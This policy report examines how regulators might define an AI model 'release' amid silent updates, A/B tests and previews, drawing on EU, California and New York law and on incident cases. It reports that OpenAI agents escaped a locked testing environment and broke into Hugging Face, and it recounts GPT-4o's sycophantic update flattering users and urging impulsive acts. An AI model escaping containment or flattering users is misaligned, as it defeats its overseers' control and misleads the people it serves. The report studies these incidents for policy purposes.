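# Defining an AI Model Release for Regulation When Models Are Updated Continuously

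## How AI models are updated, and why timing rules need a defined release

In AI regulation, a release is the event by which a developer makes a model available for use. Laws and company policies attach duties to releases, such as testing the model beforehand, publishing a report on the day, or waiting a set period before the next release. A timing rule sets when a duty is due relative to a release, and the event that starts the duty is the rule's trigger. For most products the trigger is easy to identify, such as the day a car maker starts selling a new model.

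AI developers keep changing a model after launch, test new versions on some of their users, and give selected customers early access. Some people may have used a new version well before the developer announces it, and some new versions replace old ones under the same name. To hold a developer to a deadline, a regulator has to decide which of these events counts as a release.

### What a user reaches

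A person who opens a chatbot such as ChatGPT uses several components at once, and so does a company whose software calls a model through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another). The central component is the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. The developer sets them in a large initial training run, then adjusts them in post-training, which uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to shape the model's behaviour and skills.

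An AI product also includes instructions and software around the model's weights. A system prompt is a set of written instructions that the developer places before the user's first message, usually hidden from the user. Safety filters screen requests and answers and block some of them. Tools let the model search the web, run code or operate a browser. Some products also have a router, a program that picks which of several models will answer a request, so two questions typed into the same box may go to different sets of weights.

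A developer can change any of these parts without changing the product's name. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company's public log for software developers, records that OpenAI released two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September 2026. Three days later it fixed a fault in how both models encoded images. The names stayed the same, but OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations, which suggests that the change was not trivial. OpenAI did not state whether it had changed the weights.

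A product can also get a new name without a new underlying model. On 24 November OpenAI released "Healthcare" configurations of four existing models, each paired with software tailored to clinical questions and, for web searches, a dedicated index of medical sources. By OpenAI's description, only the software around the models is new.

### Fixed versions and moving names

During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A company may offer a checkpoint to customers under a dated name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Engineers call this a pinned version or snapshot. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a user quoted the company's promise about pinned models: "we won't make changes that impact the outputs".

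An alias is a name that points to whichever model version the company currently chooses. *Managing Model Versions*, from the software vendor Pay-i, warns customers that when a provider changes that version, their code uses the new one from the next call, without notification or approval. Providers sometimes give notice. In November 2023, OpenAI's documentation gave about five weeks' warning that the name gpt-3.5-turbo would switch from a June version to a newer one, according to the forum thread *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies* (2023). An alias also doesn't always point to the newest model. A user in the *Realtime floating tag* thread complained that gpt-4o had still not moved to a version that was then six months old.

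The alias chat-latest matters most for ordinary users. OpenAI describes it as pointing to the latest model available to paying ChatGPT subscribers. The company repointed it on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, at intervals of 43, 62 and 48 days. The entries for these dates are nearly identical, and their only information about what changed is a link to further reading.

This matters a lot to some users. In *Feature Request*, another forum thread, a user asked for a dated version of the GPT-5 chat model so that researchers could reproduce their results. The user did not mind OpenAI keeping its system prompt secret, as long as the behaviour of the whole system stayed the same.

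OpenAI's API reference, as reproduced by Apidog, classifies differences in model behaviour between dated versions as "backwards-compatible", meaning they should not break a customer's software. That classification is sensible for software compatibility but inadequate for safety regulation, because a model can become much better at writing malware without breaking any customer's software.

### How a new version reaches people

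The simplest way to update a model is a checkpoint swap. The developer trains the model further, saves a new checkpoint and loads it onto the servers in place of the old one. Everyone who uses the model under its existing name gets the new weights with their next message, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. If the developer does not tell users when the change takes effect, the swap is a silent update. A developer can also make a silent update by rewriting the system prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged.

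In an A/B test, the developer gives a random share of users the new version, leaves the others on the old one, and compares results such as ratings or return visits. On a service with 100 million users, a test on 1 per cent gives the new version to a million people. It is unclear whether this counts as a release. If the results disappoint, the developer may withdraw the version without ever announcing it, and a duty that starts at announcement would never apply.

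A staged rollout can look exactly the same from outside. A small share of users also gets the new version first, but the developer has already decided to ship it and plans to widen the group step by step, stopping if something goes wrong. A 1 per cent test differs from the first 1 per cent of a rollout in the developer's intentions, which are a poor basis for a legal deadline.

In a limited preview, the developer gives selected outside users access to a model before general availability. Some previewed models never become generally available, and others do so only in an unusual sense. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI declared GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, "generally available" through a programme open only to approved organisations. A rule that applies from general availability would need to specify whether such restricted access counts.

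In internal deployment, only the developer's own staff use the model, for company work that may include building the next model. Companies do schedule internal deployment. For example, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models.

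### The kinds of timing rule

The most common timing rule requires a report at launch. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, requires developers to publish a transparency report before they deploy such a model (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further, calling for a full risk assessment before a new release or a significant update and lighter evaluations in between, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. When these requirements apply depends on how broadly "deploy" and "significant" are interpreted. A broad reading could require a new report each time chat-latest changes, while a narrow one might allow one report to cover a year of changes.

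A notice period requires the developer to tell a regulator or its customers some days before a release. AI companies already give similar notice when they withdraw a model. OpenAI commits to emailing affected customers, and according to its *Deprecations* (2026), it told users of some older audio and transcription models on 20 July 2026 that it would remove them six months later, on 20 January 2027. A notice rule for new models would require similar warning before a release, which is the event that safety regulators care about.

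A minimum interval sets how many days must pass between one release and the next, and it is the timing rule that depends most on how "release" is defined. Suppose the interval were 60 days. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November. If each named model counts as a release, every gap between these dates is too short, and the shortest is seven days. If only the first model of a new whole-number generation counts, OpenAI made one release that autumn and would have complied without changing anything.

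Periodic audits follow the calendar, so nobody has to identify a release. SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor of SB 53, would have required an independent audit every year. The legislature dropped that requirement from SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, though large developers must still publish an annual safety framework. Under an annual audit rule, a model released the day after an audit may go unaudited for most of a year. SB 53's deadlines for reporting safety incidents also avoid the need to identify a release, because they run from the discovery of the incident. The developer has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

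### Slowing releases and slowing development

One reason to slow product releases while letting research continue is that hospitals, banks and the general public mostly encounter a new capability when it appears in a product, so the release date determines how long they have had to prepare. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, giving a version of this reason. He wanted "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels", although he proposed pacing development rather than releases. A second reason is that competition puts the most pressure on launch dates. A third is that the research that continues includes safety research, much of which needs capable models to study.

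There are two serious objections to relying on rules that slow releases. First, delaying a product launch would not have prevented the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reports that OpenAI agents carried it out after escaping a locked testing environment. Second, if research continues at full speed while releases slow down, each release will be a bigger jump than the last, which a society trying to strengthen its defenses would not want. Release rules can still be useful, but a safety policy cannot consist only of slower releases.

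The best-known calls of 2026 were about pacing AI development. They asked for different things, but newspapers tended to describe them all as calls for a "slowdown".

The first was "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July from more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described these as tools for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. The blogger thezvi, who reprinted and endorsed the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, made clear that it did not call for a change of pace now.

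On 3 September, five state legislators behind the frontier AI laws of New York, Illinois and California called on the companies to immediately establish a pacing framework that the companies would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The legislators left the content of the framework, including any role for release dates, to the companies.

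Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing means taking adequate time to align and safeguard models, and having third parties confirm it, rather than halting training.

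Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated 30 November, outlined a law with five elements: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors, and pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the period begins after the training of each model that advances the frontier. It restricts one internal use of the model and does not affect when customers get it. To know when the wait starts, someone must still decide which models advance the frontier and when their training has ended, which is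 awkward if post-training continues.

OpenAI published its own proposal the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. This requirement does not include any dates.

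A company can pause training while continuing to release models. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, NDTV Profit reported, and released four GPT-6 models to its customers the same month. Anthropic's case is less clear. The Straits Times reported on 30 November that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models". But according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier that month. The pause may have come before or after those launches, or Anthropic may not regard a 5.2 as a new frontier model.

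### Three questions for any definition

A law cannot leave that sort of thing to guesswork. Any definition of release has to answer three questions:

1. What object does the developer release? If it is the weights, then a new system prompt, filter or set of tools starts no clock, however much it alters what users can do. If it is the whole product, a corrected typing error in the system prompt is a candidate.
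2. Who must have access? The answer could be the general public, any outside customer, a random 1 per cent of users who do not know they are in a test, or the developer's own staff.
3. How large a change counts? The law could measure the computing power spent on the change, the difference in what the model can do, or the difference in risk. It could also defer to the developer's version numbers, in which case the developer's marketing department will be deciding when the law applies.

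The answers are independent, so being strict on one question does not make up for being lax on another. For example, a rule might count every change to the weights, however small, but apply only once the general public has access. A developer could then give its most dangerous model to a hundred selected companies for a year and retrain it every week without ever triggering the rule.

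## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and other unannounced changes

The best-documented case of a developer retraining a model in public use is OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within five days. Most of what outsiders know about the episode comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. A company's account of its own mistake deserves some caution, but this one includes several admissions that reflect badly on OpenAI.

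### How OpenAI built and tested the update

By its own count, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since launching the model in May 2024, all aimed at personality and helpfulness. To make an update, staff test many small adjustments to the training process separately, then combine them in a single new model. The training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with a set of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The choice and weighting of these signals shape how the model behaves.

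The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from a user's earlier conversations) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI published no experiment separating the effects of the changes. If the assessment is right, a regulator can't judge an update by evaluating each change separately.

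OpenAI checks each candidate model in several ways before launch. In offline evaluations, staff test it on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics and coding, and assess its personality. Expert staff also talk to the model at length, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations can block a launch, but in April 2025 they mostly concerned what a malicious user could do with the model. OpenAI also measured hallucination (false statements presented as fact) and deception, but more to track progress than to decide on launches. If a model may be at the frontier, the company also tests whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Finally, it runs an A/B test with a small number of users.

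The April candidate generally did well in offline evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the evaluation and A/B test results despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

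In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary that borrows OpenAI's title, the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) considered launching despite testers' unease to be the company's biggest miss. This is easier to see in hindsight. A company that stopped every launch when a tester felt uneasy might launch very little, and OpenAI did not report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine.

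Still, the A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then tested whether users approved of it, so a sycophantic model would pass.

OpenAI didn't say when the A/B test ran or how many people were in it, so outsiders can't tell when members of the public first used the new model.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of the new behaviour. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) reproduced one from Reddit, in which ChatGPT called a plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius" and, according to the user, recommended putting $30,000 into the business. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT supplied lines celebrating hunger when a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. OpenAI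 said the update's effects included fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem but left the new weights in place. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back first and paying users followed on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The same article reported a suggestion from Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, that a new prompt could not fully fix the problem because training had put the behaviour into the weights.

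Any timing rule needs to allow repairs like the prompt change and the rollback. Both were changes to a model in public use, so a mandatory wait between changes would have kept the bad version online longer.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the rollback. OpenAI published no estimate of how many of them received bad advice or acted on it. If one weekly user in 10,000 made a decision they would otherwise have avoided, that would be 50,000 people. The proportion is invented, but a change of tone in a product this large matters because even a small fraction of its users is many people.

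### What OpenAI told users

OpenAI gave some public notice of the update, although it wrote that it had not proactively announced it because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. An entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* dated 25 April 2025, the second day of the rollout, lists better handling of memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" to the way the model responds. Altman also posted on X that day that the company had improved the model's "intelligence and personality", as quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025).

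Users could have learned from OpenAI's announcement that something had changed, but not that OpenAI had added a reward signal or that some of its testers had misgivings. The announcement would have satisfied a rule that required only that changes be announced, but it would have been of little use to anyone deciding whether to rely on ChatGPT for advice.

The number of updates is uncertain. OpenAI counted five major ones, but its release notes contain six dated entries for general updates to GPT-4o between August 2024 and April 2025, at intervals of 22 to 78 days. Perhaps OpenAI left out the April update or did not consider one of the others major. OpenAI began the entry for 12 August 2024 with "Bug fixes and performance improvements", which it put in quotation marks, apparently as a joke. It then wrote that it would like to tell users exactly how the responses differed, but that measuring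 and communicating such differences was still a research problem.

That explanation is at least partly fair, because a developer can't describe a change in behaviour that it hasn't measured, as the April update showed. But the developer could still report that it had changed the model and when.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to communicate about updates to ChatGPT's models "whether 'subtle' or not", and to list known limitations with each incremental update. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, to add tests for sycophancy, and in some cases to let volunteers try a version before launch. Outsiders can easily check only the promises about communication, and the release notes as of August 2026 show a mixed record on those.

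OpenAI then began announcing very small changes. Ten days after making the promise, it reported an edit to GPT-4o's system instructions that helped the model call the image generator when a user wanted a picture. In January 2026 it announced a new system prompt for the personality of GPT-5.2 Instant, ChatGPT's faster model. On 10 February it announced another update to the same model, which Altman described as "Not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). In March OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…".

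OpenAI also had two clear lapses. On 6 June 2025, five weeks after the promise, it announced that it was withdrawing a snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, which it had deployed less than a week earlier to improve the length of responses. Its monitoring tools had detected more content flags. The release notes have no entry for the deployment, so users learned of the new version from the notice of its removal. In the forum thread *OpenAI is rolling back an o4-mini snapshot* (2025), one user wondered whether the snapshot was why ChatGPT had kept flagging a request to rewrite its own text.

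The second lapse lasted longer. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a question in its Standard and Light settings, because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. It also mistakenly reduced the time in the Extended setting, which some users had chosen to get more careful answers. These changes first appear in an entry dated 4 February, when OpenAI restored the Extended setting. OpenAI had published two other notes in the intervening 25 days, and neither mentioned the changes.

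OpenAI listed known limitations for its June 2025 update to ChatGPT's voice mode, including a small loss of audio quality. It listed none for the updates to its Instant models in February, March and May 2026.

In July 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote that the company was rolling out changes to make GPT-5.6 Sol "more efficient across the board" (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI had not yet quantified the effect. The model release notes contain no entry for the changes, so a customer who followed only those notes would have missed them, even though OpenAI had not kept them secret.

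OpenAI's release notes show changes that the company disclosed late, but they can't show whether it made others that it never mentioned.

### Changes that left the weights alone

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly answers posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt for this service to direct Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, according to a statement from xAI in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast's account asked for a player's statistics.

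xAI called the change unauthorised and said that it had bypassed the company's review process for prompts, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. It had offered much the same explanation for an incident in February. After the May incident xAI put Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

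Publishing the prompt let outsiders see the next change but did not prevent the problems that followed. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added a line to the public prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line that day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

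Later that week xAI gave a different explanation. It blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, which it said had been active for 16 hours and was independent of the language model. According to the statement reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), obsolete code in the update had made Grok susceptible to existing posts on X, including extremist ones. The code may have interacted with the public instruction, but their dates differ. The instruction dated from the weekend, and 16 hours before the posts of 8 July is Monday at the earliest. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that Musk had told users a few days before that an update would "significantly" improve Grok's responses. That announcement was too vague to identify the change.

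xAI at least meant to update Grok in July. In August 2025 nobody at Anthropic decided to make Claude worse, but three faults in the systems that run the model did so anyway, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). From 5 August, Anthropic's systems sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8 per cent of requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to the way they spread traffic across servers, and the share rose to 16 per cent in the worst hour. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users fared much worse than others.

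A faulty setting introduced on 25 August caused several models to insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or to make obvious errors in code. The remaining fault was in the program that selects Claude's output. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and this separate program picks one of the likely ones. Anthropic rewrote the program in late August and removed a workaround from the previous December, believing that it had solved the older problem. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug. Without it, the program sometimes excluded the most probable token, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

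Users complained from early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from ordinary complaints. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. On 12 September it told users on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes. It published the full explanation on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began.

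Willison noted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic had previously emphasised that it does not change the weights of a released model without changing the version number. Nothing in Anthropic's account of the faults suggests that it broke this commitment, but customers still got worse answers from the weights they had requested.

Anthropic did not know that it was changing anything of substance, so a duty to give notice before a change could not have covered these faults. A law could instead require developers to report such faults within a fixed time of discovering them, much as SB 53 does for safety incidents.

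Anthropic published a similar account in April 2026, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, about Claude Code and two related products. On 4 March it had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before answering, because long waits made the program appear frozen. It notified users of that change inside the product, though many disliked the result. On 26 March it introduced a bug. Engineers had meant to delete the model's old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour, but the software deleted it at every subsequent turn, so the model continued without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Code reviews, automated tests and the staff's own use of the product all failed to catch the bug.

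On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between steps to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. After users complained, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a drop of 3 per cent, and it removed the line on 20 April. It has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the prompt. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, observed that the complaints were well founded, although the models themselves had not caused the problem.

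The evidence for a case at OpenAI in August 2026 is much weaker. In the forum thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), ChatGPT subscribers reported that a small model, GPT-5.5 mini, was answering their questions while the screen still showed 5.6 Sol. One of them cited a data field that named the small model. Someone replying on OpenAI's behalf said that the company may temporarily limit access to some models based on account activity, but gave no details of the checks, did not address the complaint about the displayed model name, and closed the thread. If the users were right, OpenAI had changed which model answered them without changing any model or prompt.

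### How far the evidence goes

The table compares the cases for which a company has confirmed the change.

| Change | Did the weights change? | Time in effect | Who noticed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Yes | About 5 days | Users; some testers had doubts before launch |
| Grok prompt, May 2025 | No | A few hours | Users of X |
| o4-mini snapshot, June 2025 | Apparently, as a new snapshot | Under a week | OpenAI's automated monitoring |
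| Grok code, July 2025 | No, according to xAI | 16 hours | Users of X |
| Claude serving faults, August to September 2025 | No | Up to 6 weeks | Users |
| GPT-5.2 Extended thinking time, January 2026 | No, a setting changed | 25 days | Not stated |
| Claude Code effort, bug and prompt, March to April 2026 | No | 34, 15 and 4 days | Users |

Only two of the seven rows involve new weights. The other five, which include the worst posts and the longest disruption, involve prompts, settings and serving software. A definition of release that covers only weights would therefore miss most of the known cases. In most rows, users noticed the problem before the developer had diagnosed it, which suggests weaknesses in testing before launch. But users tend to notice only the changes that annoy them. Willison also pointed out that complaints about declining quality often turn out to be unfounded, so complaints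 alone can't establish that a model has changed. Statistical tests, discussed in a later section, may do better.

This list is a poor basis for estimating how often updates do harm. These cases are known because many people complained or a company chose to explain itself, and an update that nobody minds gets no postmortem. Dividing the single rollback of a GPT-4o update by the six updates in the release notes gives a rate of 17 per cent, but that figure means very little. OpenAI decided which changes to list, and a company may leave a harmful update in place or withdraw a harmless one because people dislike it. A reliable estimate would need a complete record of changes, with the same tests run before and after each one, and no developer in these cases has published such a record.

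The cases also do not show that unannounced updates raise the risk of a catastrophe. They involve flattery, hate speech, bad code and reduced thinking time. Some of these can seriously harm individuals, but none of the accounts reports that an update made a model better at helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. OpenAI's failure to catch sycophancy does not by itself show that its tests would miss a dangerous capability, because it had no deployment test for sycophancy but says it tests extensively for the catastrophic risks it knows about. Showing that would require a case in which a developer tested for a dangerous capability after an update and missed one that was there.

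The withdrawn o4-mini snapshot comes closest to a safety problem, since content flags are meant to identify prohibited material. The increase in flags could mean that the model had become more likely to produce such material, or that the filters wrongly flagged responses whose length OpenAI had set out to change. OpenAI did not publish the number of flags or say what had triggered them.

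## Defining release as the first supply to outside users

The simplest definition counts a model as released on the day its developer first supplies it to someone outside the company. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all use a version of it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI use a narrower version that counts only supply to the public.

### The case for a single date

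People outside the developer can observe a first supply. If customers can call a model through an API, a regulator with an account can confirm this in a minute, without seeing the developer's training records or measuring how far the model differs from its predecessor. The developer also controls the date, so a company whose safety report isn't ready can comply by delaying supply until it is.

A clear release date matters when a new law takes effect. According to the European Commission, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models (models that can do a wide range of tasks) began to apply on 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they had already placed on the market. Two models launched in the same week could therefore have deadlines two years apart, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to exploit any vagueness in the release date.

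Lawyers also already know how to use the concept. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly note on the AI Act, describes the Act as product safety legislation "at heart". EU product law has long relied on the date when a manufacturer places a product on the market, and the Act also uses the phrase "placing on the market". Officials who have spent years deciding when a lift or a toy reached the market can apply that experience to AI, although some of their guidance fits AI badly.

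### "Placing on the market" in the EU

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the AI Act's definitions, defines placing on the market as "the first making available" of an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market (Article 3(9)). Making available means supplying the system or model for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays (Article 3(10)).

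The word "first" has a different effect here than in ordinary product law. In its slides, DG GROW (2024), the Commission department for industry and the internal market, explains that "making available" refers to each individual product, and that a manufacturer can place each one on the market only once. If a factory changes its toaster design next year, the new toasters it places on the market must meet the rules then in force. So product law automatically covers design changes, at least for goods sold individually. A model on the developer's servers has no individual units. Millions of people use the same copy or identical copies, and the developer can change all of them overnight without supplying anything that is obviously a new product.

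A developer can "supply" a model without giving the customer a copy. According to a UK government note on the EU concept, placing a product on the market requires an offer or agreement to transfer ownership, possession or some other right in it, after the manufacturing stage, but not physical delivery. This fits API access, where customers get a right to use the model while the weights stay with the developer. If an offer is enough, however, a developer that takes orders on Monday for access starting on Friday has arguably placed the model on the market on Monday, before anyone outside has used it. The AI Act's wording, supply "for distribution or use", does not settle whether an offer is enough.

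"Commercial activity" is broad. The definition covers supply free of charge, so a company can't avoid it by giving a model away or calling the free version an experiment. The phrase mainly excludes people who share software outside any business.

The supply must also take place on the Union market, although the developer can be anywhere. Article 2(1), in a copy held by AGORA, a database of AI laws, covers providers that place models on that market whether they are established in the Union or in a third country. If an American company launches a model at home in March and in Europe in June, its EU release date is in June. The Commission seems to have wanted to make the market requirement clear. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines on general-purpose models, found that the final version mentions the European market in every example, while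 the draft did not do so consistently.

Many kinds of access count. The examples include a software library, an API and a public catalogue or hub, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, another law firm's summary. The Commission's own questions and answers add downloads, cloud services and integration into applications, which would include a chatbot.

The last of these needed special treatment because a company that keeps its weights on its own servers and offers the public only a chatbot could argue that it has supplied a service rather than a model. Recital 97 of the Act, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, states that when a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and makes the system available, the model also counts as placed on the market. Recitals are explanatory passages at the start of an EU law that guide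 interpretation but do not create duties by themselves.

The guidelines are not binding either. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission stated that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But few companies will want to ignore the guidelines, because the Commission will base its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

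### Products still being tested

Manufacturers often let outsiders try products before selling them. The Commission's handbook on product law, *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), does not count two kinds of early access as placing a product on the market. The first is handing over pre-production units for testing or validation while they are still in the stage of manufacture. The second is displaying or operating a product under controlled conditions at a trade fair.

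This works well for cars, because engineers test prototypes and customers later buy different cars. With an AI model, testers and customers may use the same weights. The end of manufacture is also hard to identify, because developers continue post-training after launch. If manufacture lasts as long as the developer plans further training, almost no commercial model has ever completed it.

A more sensible reading would classify outsiders by what they do with the model. Those who probe it for faults and report them are testers, while those who use it to write their company's invoices are customers, even if the developer learns from watching them. The Blue Guide does not distinguish them this way, so a company could contest this reading.

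The AI Act's own provisions on testing give developers less room than they might expect. Article 3(63) excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model those models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". A developer can't use this exclusion to show that a model is not yet on the market, because the exclusion applies only until the model is placed on the market. Recital 97 also limits it to models used for the "sole purpose" of such work.

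Under Article 3(57) of the EU AI Act, companies can temporarily test an AI system in real-world conditions without placing it on the market, provided they meet conditions set elsewhere in the Act. The Act separately defines informed consent for the people who take part. Article 3(57) covers AI systems and does not mention general-purpose models. Even if it applied to them, it probably wouldn't cover an A/B test on users who don't know they are in it.

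### "Deploy" in California and New York

Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers "deploy" a frontier model when they make it available "to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition excludes access given to a third party "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

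SB 53's definition sets no minimum number of third parties and does not require payment, so making a model available to one outside company is enough. The definition also does not mention California, unlike an older state law on training data. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) summarizes that law as applying when a developer makes a generative AI system "publicly available to Californians for use". A private preview for ten firms would meet SB 53's definition but would not trigger the older law.

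SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a model. The report must include the model's "release date", but the statute does not define that term. A developer could deploy a model to selected customers in April, publish the report that day, and give a date in June, when the public will get access, as the release date. Another developer might give the date of first deployment, so a researcher comparing the two reports would be comparing different events.

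The exception for testing is useful because outside experts can find dangerous behaviour that a company's own staff miss, and the public benefits if they look before launch. If giving a model to a laboratory for a week of safety tests counted as deployment, the developer would have to publish its risk report before the tests had produced any results. It might therefore skip the outside tests.

The phrase "primary purpose" is hard to apply. The law does not specify whose purpose matters, though the wording most naturally refers to the developer's purpose in giving access. Developers are always interested in how people use their models. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on ratings from ordinary ChatGPT users, so in a loose sense every conversation helped to develop the model. The word "primary" has to exclude cases like that, and it probably does when people pay for a finished service, but this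 is less clear for a free version that the developer calls experimental.

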